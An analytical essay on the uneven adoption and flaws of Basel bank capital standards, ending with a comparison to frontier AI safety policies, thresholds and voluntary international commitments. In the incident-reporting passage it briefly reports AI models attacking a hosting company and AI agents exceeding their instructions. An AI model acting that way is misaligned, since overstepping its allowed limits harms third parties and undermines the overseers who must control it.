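American regulators planned to apply Basel II to about a dozen large banks and leave some 7,000 others under Basel I. A 2005 study found that the large banks' capital requirements would fall by about 15% on average, and by more than 26% at half of them. If a large bank and a community bank each needed $8 of capital for the same loan, a 15% cut would let the large bank make it with $6.80 and charge the customer less. Community banks complained to Congress, where many members have small banks in their districts and few have large ones. The FDIC, which insures deposits, also feared that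 large banks would end up with too little capital. The regulators added a temporary floor on capital requirements, kept the American leverage ratio and did not issue the rule until December 2007.

The EU adopted the same accord in 2006 without much trouble. European banks had little reason to oppose it. A study for the European Commission had estimated that the effect on their capital would range from a 3% cut to a 2% increase, and many smaller banks could use a simple version of the internal models.

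The positions were reversed for Basel III. Savings banks, cooperative banks and other lenders in continental Europe had asked the Committee to count certain mixtures of debt and shares as capital, and to lower the risk weight on loans to small businesses. The Committee refused. The banks then took the same requests to Brussels, where business associations joined them in warning that companies would lose credit, and they got much of what the Committee had refused. A British Treasury minister complained in 2012, "We are not implementing the Basel agreement". In the United States, community banks won relief from parts of Basel III, but the largest banks faced additional requirements, and the country's overall grade was one step better than the EU's.

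The number of people able to block a rule, which Quaglia considered as an explanation, cannot account for this record, because both jurisdictions had many such people throughout, yet each followed one accord and not the other. The two-stage account fits the record better, but it rests on four cases. Those cases could also be explained more simply. American legislators feared banks holding too little capital, so they resisted an accord that lowered it, while European legislators feared expensive credit, so they resisted an accord that raised its cost. The last part of Basel III is a useful test of both explanations because the main disputes over adopting it came after Quaglia's study.

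### The American retreat

The Committee published most of this last part in December 2017. It revised how banks measure credit risk, replaced the models for operational risk with a formula, and added the output floor, which limits how far a bank can lower its risk-weighted assets by using its own models. The new market-risk rules followed in January 2019. Because of the pandemic, the Committee delayed the start by a year, to 1 January 2023. The American agencies did not propose their version until July 2023.

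That proposal covered every bank with assets of $100 billion or more. It went beyond Basel in some respects, which Haas, Aguggia and colleagues (2026) report was a common criticism. The agencies expected it to raise capital requirements by 16% for the affected banking groups, and by 19% for the very largest.

The banks responded with an unusually public campaign. They paid for television advertisements, prepared to sue, and sent their chief executives to tell the Senate that mortgages and business loans would cost more. Housing groups, farmers who use derivatives and renewable energy developers also objected to particular provisions. In March 2024, Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell told Congress to expect broad changes. That September, Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, outlined a version that would raise the largest banks' requirements by 9%, but the agencies never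 issued it as a formal proposal.

After the 2024 election, Michelle Bowman took over Barr's post, and Barr stayed on as an ordinary governor. Legislators and businesses kept up the pressure. In December 2025, nearly all the Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee urged regulators in a letter, *Committee Republicans Call for Balanced Approach to Basel III Endgame Capital Rules* (2025), not to restrict credit unnecessarily. A coalition of business groups made a similar appeal that month, according to the Real Estate Roundtable's *Regulators Signal Capital Relief as House Hearing Sharpens Focus on Bank Requirements* (2025).

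The agencies published a new proposal on 19 March 2026. Only the largest and most international banks would have to use the new method, though others could choose it. The Fed's board approved the proposal six to one, with Barr against. The proposal set no compliance date (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). On 1 December Bowman told Congress that she expected the Fed to vote on final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). The Fed then scheduled the vote for 10 December (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, citing the Fed's meeting notice). As of 6 December, nearly four years after the due date, the United States still had no final rule.

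This history supports half of Quaglia's account. Regulators agreed to a standard in Basel, and a coalition of banks, their customers and legislators reopened it at home. But the largest banks led the campaign, and Quaglia's account expects them to win in Basel and have no need to fight later. Quaglia also ruled out party politics as a cause of the earlier episodes, because legislators from both parties had joined in. Party mattered more this time. Republicans pressed for lighter rules, and five Democratic senators argued that the March proposal was so light that it broke the law. The Fed changed its position more because its new vice chair agreed with the critics than because it gave way to Congress.

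The simpler explanation fits the evidence less well. American politicians who had resisted lower capital requirements in 2005 resisted higher ones in 2023, after memories of the financial crisis had faded.

### What the March 2026 proposal would change

The agencies estimated that the largest banks' common equity requirements would fall by about 4.8%, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026). This figure combines the effects of the American version of Basel III, a change to the surcharge on the most important banks, and changes to the Fed's annual stress tests, though it is often quoted as the effect of Basel III alone. On its own, the Basel part would raise requirements for operational and market risk, and the agencies expected the stress-test changes to offset most of that increase.

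The 4.8% is therefore a poor measure of how far the proposal departs from the Basel standard, because it compares the proposal with the current American rules rather than with a faithful version of the standard. In a dissent published by the Federal Reserve (2026), Barr counted more than 20 material departures that lower capital and warned of a "race to the bottom" if other countries copied them. Banking Dive quotes him as saying that each might be defensible on its own, but that together they would make the framework significantly weaker.

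The proposal clearly departs from the Basel text in at least two places. In the formula for operational risk, it would cut the income and expenses from investment management and similar services by 70% compared with the Basel method, on the ground that these services have produced fewer losses. It would also give a 65% risk weight to a loan to any company the bank itself rates investment grade, if the bank's rating system meets certain conditions. A loan of 100 to such a company would need 5.2 of capital instead of 8. In countries that do not use rating agencies, the Basel text allows this weight only for companies with securities listed on an exchange.

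Bowman defended the proposal by arguing that every country has to adapt the standard to its own law and banks. In a statement released by the Federal Reserve (2026), she said the largest departure was removing internal models for credit risk, which makes American requirements higher than those of foreign competitors. She is right about the effect, but it is odd to call the removal a departure, since Basel lets regulators forbid the models. The extra strictness also would not offset other faults in a peer review.

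With those models removed, the proposal would keep models only for market risk, and the agencies decided not to apply the output floor there, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*. Although the floor is a central part of Basel III, omitting it would make no difference for most banks. A bank that uses standard methods for everything except market risk can fall below the 72.5% floor only if its market-risk model makes its total risk-weighted assets more than 27.5% lower than they would be under standard methods.

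| | Bank that mostly lends | Bank that mostly trades |
|---|---|---|
| Credit and other risks, standard method | 85 | 45 |
| Market risk, standard method | 15 | 55 |
| Market risk, bank's model | 6 | 20 |
| Total using the model | 91 | 65 |
| Output floor | 72.5 | 72.5 |

The first bank would stay above the floor even if its model showed no market risk. The second would have to use 72.5 under the Basel rule but 65 under the American proposal, which would lower its required capital by 0.6 at a minimum ratio of 8%. The omission therefore matters mainly for a few banks with very large trading businesses, which are also the banks European regulators worry about most.

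The courts may yet rule on whether the proposal is legal. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 forbids regulators to set large banks' risk-based requirements below those that apply to banks generally. Roland (2026) reported in *US bank capital plans violate Dodd-Frank Act, senators, law professors say* that the senators argued the proposal does this. The agencies seem to have anticipated the objection. Sullivan & Cromwell suggest that the agencies let any bank choose the large banks' method partly so that the method would count as a generally applicable rule.

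### Waiting for the United States

The EU began applying most of its version on 1 January 2025, two years late, but postponed the rules on market risk. The old rules use value at risk, typically the loss that a bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Two portfolios can both have a value at risk of 10 even if one loses 11 on its worst days and the other loses 40. The new models use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, which would be higher for the second portfolio.

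Trading is also the business in which European banks compete most directly with American ones. A pension fund can easily buy a derivative from a bank in New York, while a shopkeeper in Lyon is unlikely to borrow from one. The EU's legislators had therefore given the Commission power to postpone the market-risk rules by up to two years if other large jurisdictions did not apply them. The Commission postponed them by one year in July 2024 and by another in June 2025, which moved the start to 1 January 2027. Both times it cited the American delay and the need for fair competition. In late 2025 it consulted on temporary relief that would cancel much of the increase in capital requirements for up to three years from the new start date.

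Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, postponed the whole package three times, moving the start from January 2025 to January 2027. When it announced the third delay, in January 2025, it cited uncertainty about when the United States would act, as well as the competitiveness and growth of the British economy. It later proposed delaying the new market-risk models until 2028.

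These delays put hardly any pressure on Washington, though they could be described as retaliation. They protect European banks from a disadvantage, but they also spare the Frankfurt and London subsidiaries of American banks, which the new rules would also have covered. In 1987 the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England hinted that foreign banks might lose access to New York and London. Neither the EU nor Britain publicly threatened to shut out American banks over Basel III, and shutting them out would have harmed Europe's own financial centres.

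In terms of the earlier example with two regulators, Europe was behaving like a country that will be strict if it is confident that its rival will be too. That is better than preferring to be lax whatever the rival does, because a credible American rule could bring Europe back to the standard. But it lets the United States set the timetable. The March proposal gave no compliance date, and this mattered in Europe too because the Commission had no start date to match.

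### How much members had adopted by September 2026

Some other members did not wait. China began applying its version of the new rules in January 2024, and Japan began applying them to its large international banks at the end of March. The Basel Committee counted progress as of 30 September 2026 across all its members except Russia.

| Final Basel III rules | Share of members |
|---|---|
| Credit risk, operational risk and the output floor in force | Around 85% |
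| All rules published | Three quarters |
| Capital for the worsening credit of derivatives counterparties in force | Nearly 70% |
| All rules in force | 47% |
| Market-risk rules in force | More than 40% |

(The last two figures fit together only if the share for market risk is at least 47%, since a member with every rule in force must have the market-risk rules too.)

Only three members had published further rules since September 2025, and the market-risk rules had taken effect in just one more. The Committee nonetheless expects adoption to be nearly complete in the first half of 2027, because almost all members have announced start dates no later than April of that year. Announced dates have not been very reliable so far, as Britain's three postponements show.

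The percentages also give every member the same weight. The Committee's review timetable lists 19 jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. If the percentages use the same list, 47% means nine members and 85% means 16. The United States counts as much as Argentina, though American banks do far more international business. A measure weighted by banks' cross-border lending or trading would show much less progress than the Committee's figures do.

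A rule in force can still be weaker than the one the Committee agreed. The Committee allowed members to raise the output floor gradually, from 50% in 2023 to 72.5% in 2028. The EU and Britain adopted the same final figure but a later timetable.

| Output floor | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel timetable | 60% | 65% | 70% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| EU | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 70% | 72.5% |
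| Britain | None | None | 60% | 65% | 70% | 72.5% |

Suppose a bank's models give risk-weighted assets of 50 and the standard methods give 100. In 2026 the bank would have to use 65 under the Basel timetable but only 55 under the EU's. With a capital requirement of 8%, that reduces the capital it needs from 5.2 to 4.4. The EU nevertheless belongs to the 85% with the floor in force.

Canada, an early adopter with strict rules, had raised its floor to 67.5% by 2024, well ahead of the Basel timetable. But in February 2025 its supervisor halted increases until further notice because other countries were moving so slowly. Even if the pause continues, Canada will not fall behind the timetable until 2027.

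### Lateness or unravelling

Barr feared that American laxity would spread. A capital rule becomes more costly to keep as more competitors drop it, so the departure of the largest member could lead others to follow. The delays in the EU and Britain and the pause in Canada are consistent with the start of such a process. All three have banks that compete with Wall Street, and the EU and Britain cited the United States when explaining their delays.

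The same events can also be read more calmly, since members have often adopted Basel standards late and with local changes. The United States took more than three years to issue its Basel II rule, and the EU has kept its discount for loans to small businesses since 2013. Neither the delay nor the discount stopped the standards from spreading. Around 85% of members put the new credit rules and the output floor into force without an American rule. The United States has not left, and its March 2026 proposal follows the structure of Basel III. The agencies' joint announcement, *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (Federal Reserve, 2026), describes the proposal as implementing the final parts of the agreement.

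The EU adopted Basel II in 2006 while the Americans hesitated, but this precedent offers limited reassurance because the Commission expected the accord to reduce European banks' capital requirements by an average of 5%. A jurisdiction gives up nothing by following a standard alone if the standard lowers its own banks' costs. The final part of Basel III raises requirements for many European banks, and the EU has been much less willing to go first on the rules where American competition is strongest.

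The 85% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many of those members wrote their rules when they still expected the United States to follow. Repealing a rule takes time and attracts attention, so members might keep one for some years even if they would not adopt it today. American delay did not stop adoption, but it is not yet clear how members will respond to a final American rule that is openly weaker than Basel's.

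Researchers could test whether American delay leads other members to delay by looking at which members postponed the rules and when. If it does, postponements should follow news of American delays, be most common where banks compete with American ones, and affect trading before ordinary lending. If members are late for their own reasons, such as slow legislatures or too few staff, their postponements should have little to do with American delays or competition with American banks. The evidence so far favours the first explanation for the market-risk rules but not for the credit rules, which the EU kept in force after it had become clear that the United States would be years late and probably more lenient.

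It would be harder to separate an American effect from a general shift toward lighter rules. Governments in Europe have been anxious about slow growth, and a minister who wants lighter rules for domestic reasons will find it convenient to blame the Americans. Britain cited both growth and American delay. The explanation could be tested once the United States has a final rule and a start date. A government that was really waiting for fair competition should then go ahead. If it asks for further relief instead, American delay was probably more of an excuse.

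The content of the next changes matters more than their dates. A year's postponement of the market-risk rules fits either reading. The evidence of unravelling would be much stronger if the EU made its temporary relief permanent, Canada lowered its floor instead of pausing it, or several members cut their risk weights for company loans to match the American 65%. The calmer reading would be considerably more plausible if the EU and Britain started on 1 January 2027 as planned and kept their credit rules while American banks had looser ones.

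Banks' actual capital would be the best evidence, since a government can keep its rules unchanged but tell supervisors to be lenient, or relax the rules while its banks keep the capital they have. The Committee's peer reviewers are not due to grade the EU and the United States on these rules until 2029, and they will compare each with the Basel text, not assess how it would have acted if the other had behaved differently.

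## When the common standard is wrong

A standard can do harm even when governments adopt it on time and enforce it honestly, because the rule itself may be wrong. Putting more pressure on governments is a sensible remedy when a good standard fails to spread, but when the standard is bad, it leads more banks into the same mistake.

*Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*, a review for the Basel Committee by Jackson, Furfine and colleagues (1999), found that large banks had learned to raise their capital ratios under Basel I without becoming safer. The standard had looked like a success for its first decade. The review reported that around 100 countries had applied it by 1999, and that the average capital ratio of major banks in the Group of Ten rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. Weak banks also seemed to rebuild their capital faster under a firm rule.

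### Selling safe loans and keeping risky ones

Basel I required banks to hold capital of 8 against every company loan of 100. Greenspan (1998), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, pointed out in *The Role of Capital in Optimal Banking Supervision and Regulation* that large banks' own calculations of the capital such a loan needed ranged from less than 1 to well over 30. A bank that thinks a loan needs only 1 has reason to sell it rather than hold 8 against it. If the bank thinks a loan needs 20, it can keep the loan and hold only 8. Rearranging business in this way, to lower the capital requirement without a matching fall in risk, is called regulatory arbitrage.

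The main method was securitisation. A bank sells loans to a separate company created for the purpose, which raises the money by selling securities to investors. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, a bank has loans of 200 and capital of 24, a capital ratio of 12%. It sells 42 of the loans to the separate company, which raises 40 from investors and borrows the other 2 from the bank. Investors are repaid first, so the bank bears the first 2 of any losses. If the loans are good, losses will rarely exceed 2, so the bank has kept nearly all the risk.

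The Accord treated the 2 as if the bank had already lost it, which made the ratio (24 − 2) ÷ 158, or 13.9%. The bank could raise the ratio further by having the separate company make the loans from the start. The 2 then counted as an ordinary loan, and the ratio became 24 ÷ 160, or 15%.

| | Losses the bank bears on the loans moved | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Bank keeps all 200 of loans | All | 12% |
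| Bank sells 42 and lends 2 to the separate company | The first 2 | 13.9% |
| Separate company makes the 42 of loans and borrows 2 from the bank | The first 2 | 15% |
| Bank sells 40 outright | None | 15% |

A bank that kept most of the risk could therefore report the same ratio as one that had passed all of it to investors. In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (1998), an official described an "avalanche" of financial innovations that evaded or exploited the rule. By March 1998 the ten largest American banking groups had more than $200 billion of such securities outstanding, not counting mortgages, equal on average to over a quarter of their loans. Banks also securitised for other reasons, such as cheaper funding, so the capital rule does not explain all of it.

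Greenspan partly welcomed the practice. Without it, an 8% requirement might have driven banks out of lending to the safest companies. But as a bank moved more safe loans off its balance sheet, a larger share of its remaining loans was risky enough to need more than 8% capital. The bank's reported capital ratio could rise while its remaining loans became riskier on average.

Basel I also encouraged short-term lending across borders. The Accord favoured a group of mostly rich countries, and a loan to a bank outside that group had a risk weight of 100% if it ran for more than a year but 20% if it ran for less. Shortening a loan of 100 from 13 months to 11 therefore cut the capital it needed from 8 to 1.6. Jackson and colleagues compared countries with equal credit ratings and found that banks' lending to the less favoured ones was more concentrated in short-term loans. The Cato Institute's *International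 Banking Regulation* argues that the Accord, by encouraging such loans, contributed to the Asian crisis of 1997–98, when foreign lenders could leave quickly.

### Capital before the 2008 crisis

A main aim of Basel II was to end this arbitrage, according to Euromoney's *Regulatory arbitrage*. Basel II's use of internal models brought a bank's capital requirement closer to its own view of risk, but also made it more profitable for the bank to take an optimistic view.

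Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, was an early user. Its supervisor approved its models in June 2007, and in July the bank raised its interim dividend by 30% because it now needed less capital. In September its depositors queued to withdraw their money, and the government nationalised the bank the following February.

Other troubled banks reported ratios well above the minimum. Lehman Brothers put its Tier 1 ratio, which counts only better-quality capital, at about 11% five days before it filed for bankruptcy in September 2008. The Basel minimum was 4%. Citigroup had a Tier 1 ratio of 8.2% and a total ratio of 11.6% when American authorities rescued it late that year, according to American Banker's *Risk Lies in the Risk-Based Capital Approach of Basel III*. Iceland's banks had also looked sound shortly before they collapsed.

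Some of these ratios may have been accurate. Northern Rock and Lehman ran out of funding, and a capital ratio does not measure whether lenders will renew their loans. But lenders pulled back partly because they no longer trusted banks' valuations of their assets, and the ratios did not reassure them.

American Banker also cites a comparison of countries from an OECD journal, in which banking sectors with higher ratios entered the crisis with more debt relative to their capital and lost more. The comparison is too small to establish a cause, but risk weighting could produce this pattern. A bank with assets of 1,000, all weighted at 20%, has risk-weighted assets of 200. With capital of 20, it reports a ratio of 10%. A bank with 1,000 of ordinary company loans, weighted at 100%, and capital of 90 reports only 9%, although it can absorb more than four times the loss.

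Most of the blame for the build-up belongs to Basel I and national rules, because Basel II arrived too late. American banks were not yet using it, and European banks could use its most advanced models only from 2008. Basel II also had serious faults. In 2008, Blundell-Wignall and Atkinson objected that its capital requirements would rise in bad times and that it did not systematically penalise concentrated lending. A bank might therefore need more capital just as losses were using it up, and it could lend everything to one region without having to hold extra capital.

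### The same borrowers, different ratios

The Basel Committee tested whether banks' models gave comparable answers by having 32 large international banks estimate the risk of the same governments, banks and companies (*Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book*, 2013). It could not test this from published ratios alone, because a bank with riskier customers should have higher risk weights. The Committee also examined supervisory data from more than 100 banks and found that differences in their assets explained most of the variation in their average risk weights. The rest came partly from differences in how banks and supervisors applied the rules.

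The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky each one was. Estimates varied least for companies and most for governments, which rarely default and so leave little data. The Committee calculated that these differences could move some outlying banks' reported ratios as much as two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark, though most banks fell within a narrower range.

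Suppose two banks at the extremes have the same borrowers and capital of 10 each. One reports a ratio of 8%, which implies risk-weighted assets of 125. The other reports 12%, which implies 83.3. At an 8% minimum, the cautious bank has no spare capital, while the optimistic one could pay out 3.3 and still comply. An investor comparing the two ratios would prefer the bank with the more optimistic model.

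In a similar exercise that January, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme* (2013), 15 banks assessed a hypothetical trading portfolio. Neither exercise could show whether a low estimate was an honest judgement or an attempt to save capital. A later working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, summarised in Finadium's *BIS*, offers some evidence that banks were trying to save capital. It compared banks' own figures for 2001–16 with estimates of risk implied by market prices. The market estimates were higher, and differences in risk-weighted assets were associated with how tightly capital requirements constrained a bank. Low estimates help banks most when they are short of capital, but those banks may also hold assets that are harder to judge.

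### Romano's case for different rules

In *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (2019), the legal scholar Roberta Romano argues that the trouble lies partly in having a common rule at all, since regulators don't know what risks will arise. Basel I gave mortgages a lower risk weight than company loans, which was reasonable when the Committee drafted it because banks lent mainly to home buyers with good credit. By the mid-2000s, American lenders were making subprime mortgages to people with poor credit and relying on rising house prices for repayment, but the lower weight still applied.

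Risk weights also influence what banks buy. A bank needed $80 of capital for every $1,000 it lent to companies, $40 for every $1,000 of mortgages, and $16 for every $1,000 of highly rated mortgage-backed securities. The $40 needed for $1,000 of mortgages could instead support $2,500 of those securities.

Romano argues that because banks in many countries faced similar risk weights, they made similar investments and lost money together when those investments failed. In January 2007 commercial banks sponsored $714 billion of short-term dollar debt backed by such assets, and non-US banks sponsored $412 billion of it. On average, banks also held more mortgage securities than insurers, pension funds or hedge funds, which the Basel rules did not cover.

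Romano therefore wants countries to be able to depart from the common rule. *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* proposes that other members review each departure before approving it, monitor its effects, and withdraw permission if it increases global risk. A country might, for example, replace risk weights with a simple leverage ratio and a requirement to issue debt that absorbs losses before other debt does. Regulators could then compare results and learn which rules worked.

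Separate rules make it much less likely that every country fails at once. If ten countries each have an independent 10% chance of writing a disastrous rule, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion, compared with 10% if they share one rule. But separate rules also raise the chance that at least one country fails, from 10% to about 65%. If a banking collapse in one country brings down the others, separate rules are more dangerous than a shared one. Romano thinks the 2008 crisis might have stayed largely American without the common rules. That is plausible for losses on mortgage securities but less so for the panic in lending between banks.

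The evidence that a common standard caused the mistake is also weaker than it first appears. Before the United States moved to Basel II, its own rule already let banks use credit ratings to set capital for these securities. Bank managers may also copy one another without any rule, because investors find it harder to blame a manager when everybody loses money. Romano accepts this, but replies that the Basel weights steered the managers toward particular assets.

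### Replies to Romano

Governments free to choose their own rules might compete by loosening them, as supervisors feared in the 1980s. The economist Lawrence White describes both this fear and the opposing view, that much national regulation is inefficient and competition between governments would improve it. In a paper quoted by Board Agenda (2011), Romano called regulatory arbitrage "a valuable, and little appreciated, hedge against systemic failure". Governments' departures from the common standard give more support to the fear. The EU's exemption for derivatives and most of the disputed American changes of 2026 lower capital requirements, and they resulted more from lobbying than from any wish to experiment.

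Romano's review process is meant to stop harmful departures from the common standard, but it relies on regulators to recognize them, and her first premise is that regulators do this badly. Subprime mortgages seemed to work from 1998 to 2006, so regulators monitoring them throughout that period might have found nothing wrong.

Defenders of the Basel standards can also answer that the standards are minimums, which leave room for national differences. The BIS reported in 2026 that total capital requirements for the largest banks ranged from an average of almost 12% of risk-weighted assets in some jurisdictions to almost 17% in others. Canada had its own limit on banks' total borrowing before the crisis, and none of its banks failed. But a higher ratio does not correct a bad risk weight. If a country raises its minimum from 8% to 12%, a company loan of 100 needs 12 of capital and a mortgage security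 of the same size with a 20% weight needs 2.4, so the security still needs only a fifth as much capital. To change that proportion, the country would have to raise the weight itself. Transcend's *The Harm of Regulatory Disharmony in Global Finance* adds that stricter national rules can encourage arbitrage, since banks can move business to places that apply only the minimum.

Basel III's leverage ratio addresses more of the criticism. A bank whose only assets were 1,000 of mortgage securities would have needed 16 of capital under the old risk weights, but a 3% leverage ratio requires 30. Romano says a simple leverage ratio would not push banks towards the same assets, so her objection is mainly to common risk weights, not to every common rule.

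Even so, the leverage ratio is only a partial check. A bank with 500 of company loans and 500 of these securities needs 48 of capital under the risk weights, more than the 30 the leverage ratio requires. It can therefore buy another 100 of securities with only 1.6 more capital. A leverage ratio alone would have the opposite fault, because it requires as much capital for a government bond as for a loan to a failing company. The two rules work better together, because a bank that minimises one requirement may still be limited by the other.

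Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, were more concerned about diversity among banks than diversity among rules. They complained that Basel III ignored how similar the largest banks had become. A common standard could in principle charge banks more for being similar, but regulators would have to agree on how to measure similarity.

### How long corrections took

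Greenspan said that regulators had understood the weaknesses of Basel I even while drafting it, but the table's count starts only at a clear official warning.

| Fault | Warning | Revised standard agreed | Due to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One risk weight for all company loans | February 1998 | June 2004 | End of 2006, or end of 2007 for the most advanced models |
| Models that disagree about the same borrowers | July 2013 | December 2017 | January 2023, with the full output floor in 2028 |

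The first correction was due almost nine years after the warning. The second was due nine and a half years after it, or more than fourteen counting the full output floor. Several members then missed the later dates. The Committee acted faster after the financial crisis. In July 2009 it raised capital requirements for trading and complex securitisations, with a deadline at the end of 2011. But the leverage ratio agreed in 2010 did not become a binding part of the standard until 2018.

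The need for international agreement explains only part of the delay. Because Basel sets a minimum, American regulators could have acted alone to require more capital for subprime mortgages. Romano notes that both political parties wanted more people on low incomes to own homes, and that lenders outside the banking system made many of the loans. Regulators also disagreed about whether to act against a suspected bubble before it burst.

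A quicker revision might only have introduced the next mistake sooner. In American Banker's *Greenspan Tells Regulators to Stop Playing Politics with Capital Rules*, Greenspan called the 1988 Accord "obsolescent", blamed politics for delaying its replacement, and urged other regulators to embrace banks' internal models. The Committee embraced them in 2004, and nine years later it was measuring how much they differed.

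## Frontier AI safety standards and who has adopted them

No committee of governments has written a text for frontier AI comparable to the Basel Committee's standards for banks. The Basel Committee took years to correct its mistakes, but every supervisor knew which text needed correcting. The most detailed safety rules for frontier AI are policies that developers write for themselves. There are also voluntary technical standards and, in a few jurisdictions, laws.

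| | Who writes it | Example | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The developer, which can also rewrite it | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Criticism, or a fine where a law makes the policy binding |
| Technical standard | Committees of national standards bodies and industry experts | ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risk | Nothing, unless a law or contract refers to the standard |
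| Law | A legislature or regulator | The EU's AI Act | Fines or orders |

### What the standards contain

The company policies have much in common, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, publishes a comparison of them. A developer typically names a few severe dangers, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. For each, it sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. A common threshold is the ability to give a person with little training substantial help in making a biological weapon.

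The developer then tests for that ability. It may ask the model expert questions, have the model try to break into a simulated computer network, or compare how well novices do a task with and without the model's help. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer is supposed to add safeguards or withhold the model. Safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, screening its answers with a separate program, and monitoring accounts for misuse.

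Most policies also cover the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. A developer that publishes its weights, as several leading Chinese companies do, gives up this protection and cannot recall the model if someone later finds a dangerous ability.

Laws often start from a cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training, because a regulator can check it without judging what the model can do. Engineers estimate it roughly as

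training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That exceeds the 10²⁵ at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but not the 10²⁶ in California's law. If better methods let the developer reach the same ability with a tenth of the computation, the model would fall below both.

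*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes compute thresholds as a first filter. It cites proposals for limits between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, and one suggestion that regulators revise the limits every couple of months.

Capability thresholds track the real danger more closely but are harder to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the risk that AI speeds up AI research beyond human control. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Even with extensive confidential data, METR could not determine whether they had.

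Measurement is part of the difficulty. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, summarised a METR report in a letter to a British parliamentary committee. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the increase. If the old rate was 1 and the new rate is 2, that estimate puts AI's contribution between 0.5 and 1. An assessor who set a threshold of 0.75 for AI's contribution could not tell from this whether Anthropic had crossed it.

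Incident reporting needs less judgement. A developer tells a regulator or the public when a model causes serious harm or escapes its limits. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, in 2026, and that from late August new cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions came to light every week or two. Outsiders may never learn of an AI agent's misbehaviour inside the company that built it, whereas a bank's bad loans eventually show up as missed payments.

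### Technical standards

The main international committee for AI standards is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National delegations, including China's, have equal votes. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) credits the committee with standards on terminology, the robustness of neural networks and risk management. The paper also describes the process as slow. The committee typically revises a standard every five years and responds to members' proposals instead of setting its own agenda.

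These standards mostly concern how a company organises its work. A developer can obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certification, for example, by showing that it assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and keeps records. Certification does not limit what its models may be able to do.

Researchers at Oxford proposed combining the two approaches, according to PYMNTS's *Oxford Study Says AI Safety Should Build on Existing Global Standards*. When a model crossed a company's capability threshold, the company would have to start the kind of documented review that ISO standards already describe. This would make companies' decisions easier to audit. But their thresholds could still differ, so two companies could follow the procedure perfectly and release models that pose very different levels of danger.

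### Voluntary international arrangements

Government specialists cooperate mainly through a network of national institutes that test AI models. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China does not belong to the network but has its own association for dealing with foreign institutes.

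The name no longer includes the word "safety", and the new name describes the work fairly. Members have tested the same models together, including in a 2025 exercise on whether AI agents working in several languages would leak sensitive information or assist fraud and cyberattacks. The main purpose was to improve the tests rather than to grade the models. It is better to do this early, so that members can find out whether their tests give inconsistent results before anyone depends on them. The Basel Committee made similar comparisons of banks' models only after banks had been using them to set capital for years.

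The network met again in Seoul in 2026. It does not require its members to adopt anything, and they don't all want the same things from it. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the US institute, said the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement. Regulators on the Basel Committee also defend national interests, but each has promised to implement the text they produce.

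Sixteen companies made a more specific promise at the Seoul summit in May 2024 by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. Each agreed to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it considered intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. Among Chinese developers, Zhipu AI was one of the first signatories, MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign.

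About a dozen companies had published policies by the end of 2025, so the commitment had some effect, but the others faced no penalty. IOSCO could at least take away a regulator's vote, while the Seoul signatories belong to no organisation that could expel them.

The Group of Seven had already published a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023, under its Hiroshima process. The code lists eleven actions, including testing before release, reporting incidents and protecting model weights. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has collected companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they apply the code. About twenty organisations took part in the first round. The OECD publishes the answers but does not check them. This is roughly equivalent to the self-assessment that begins an FSAP assessment, without the visit that follows.

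| | Who takes part | Is China in? | What becomes public | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | Nine countries and the EU | No | Testing methods and some joint results | Members have no duties to breach |
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies | Three Chinese companies | Each company's own policy | No penalty |
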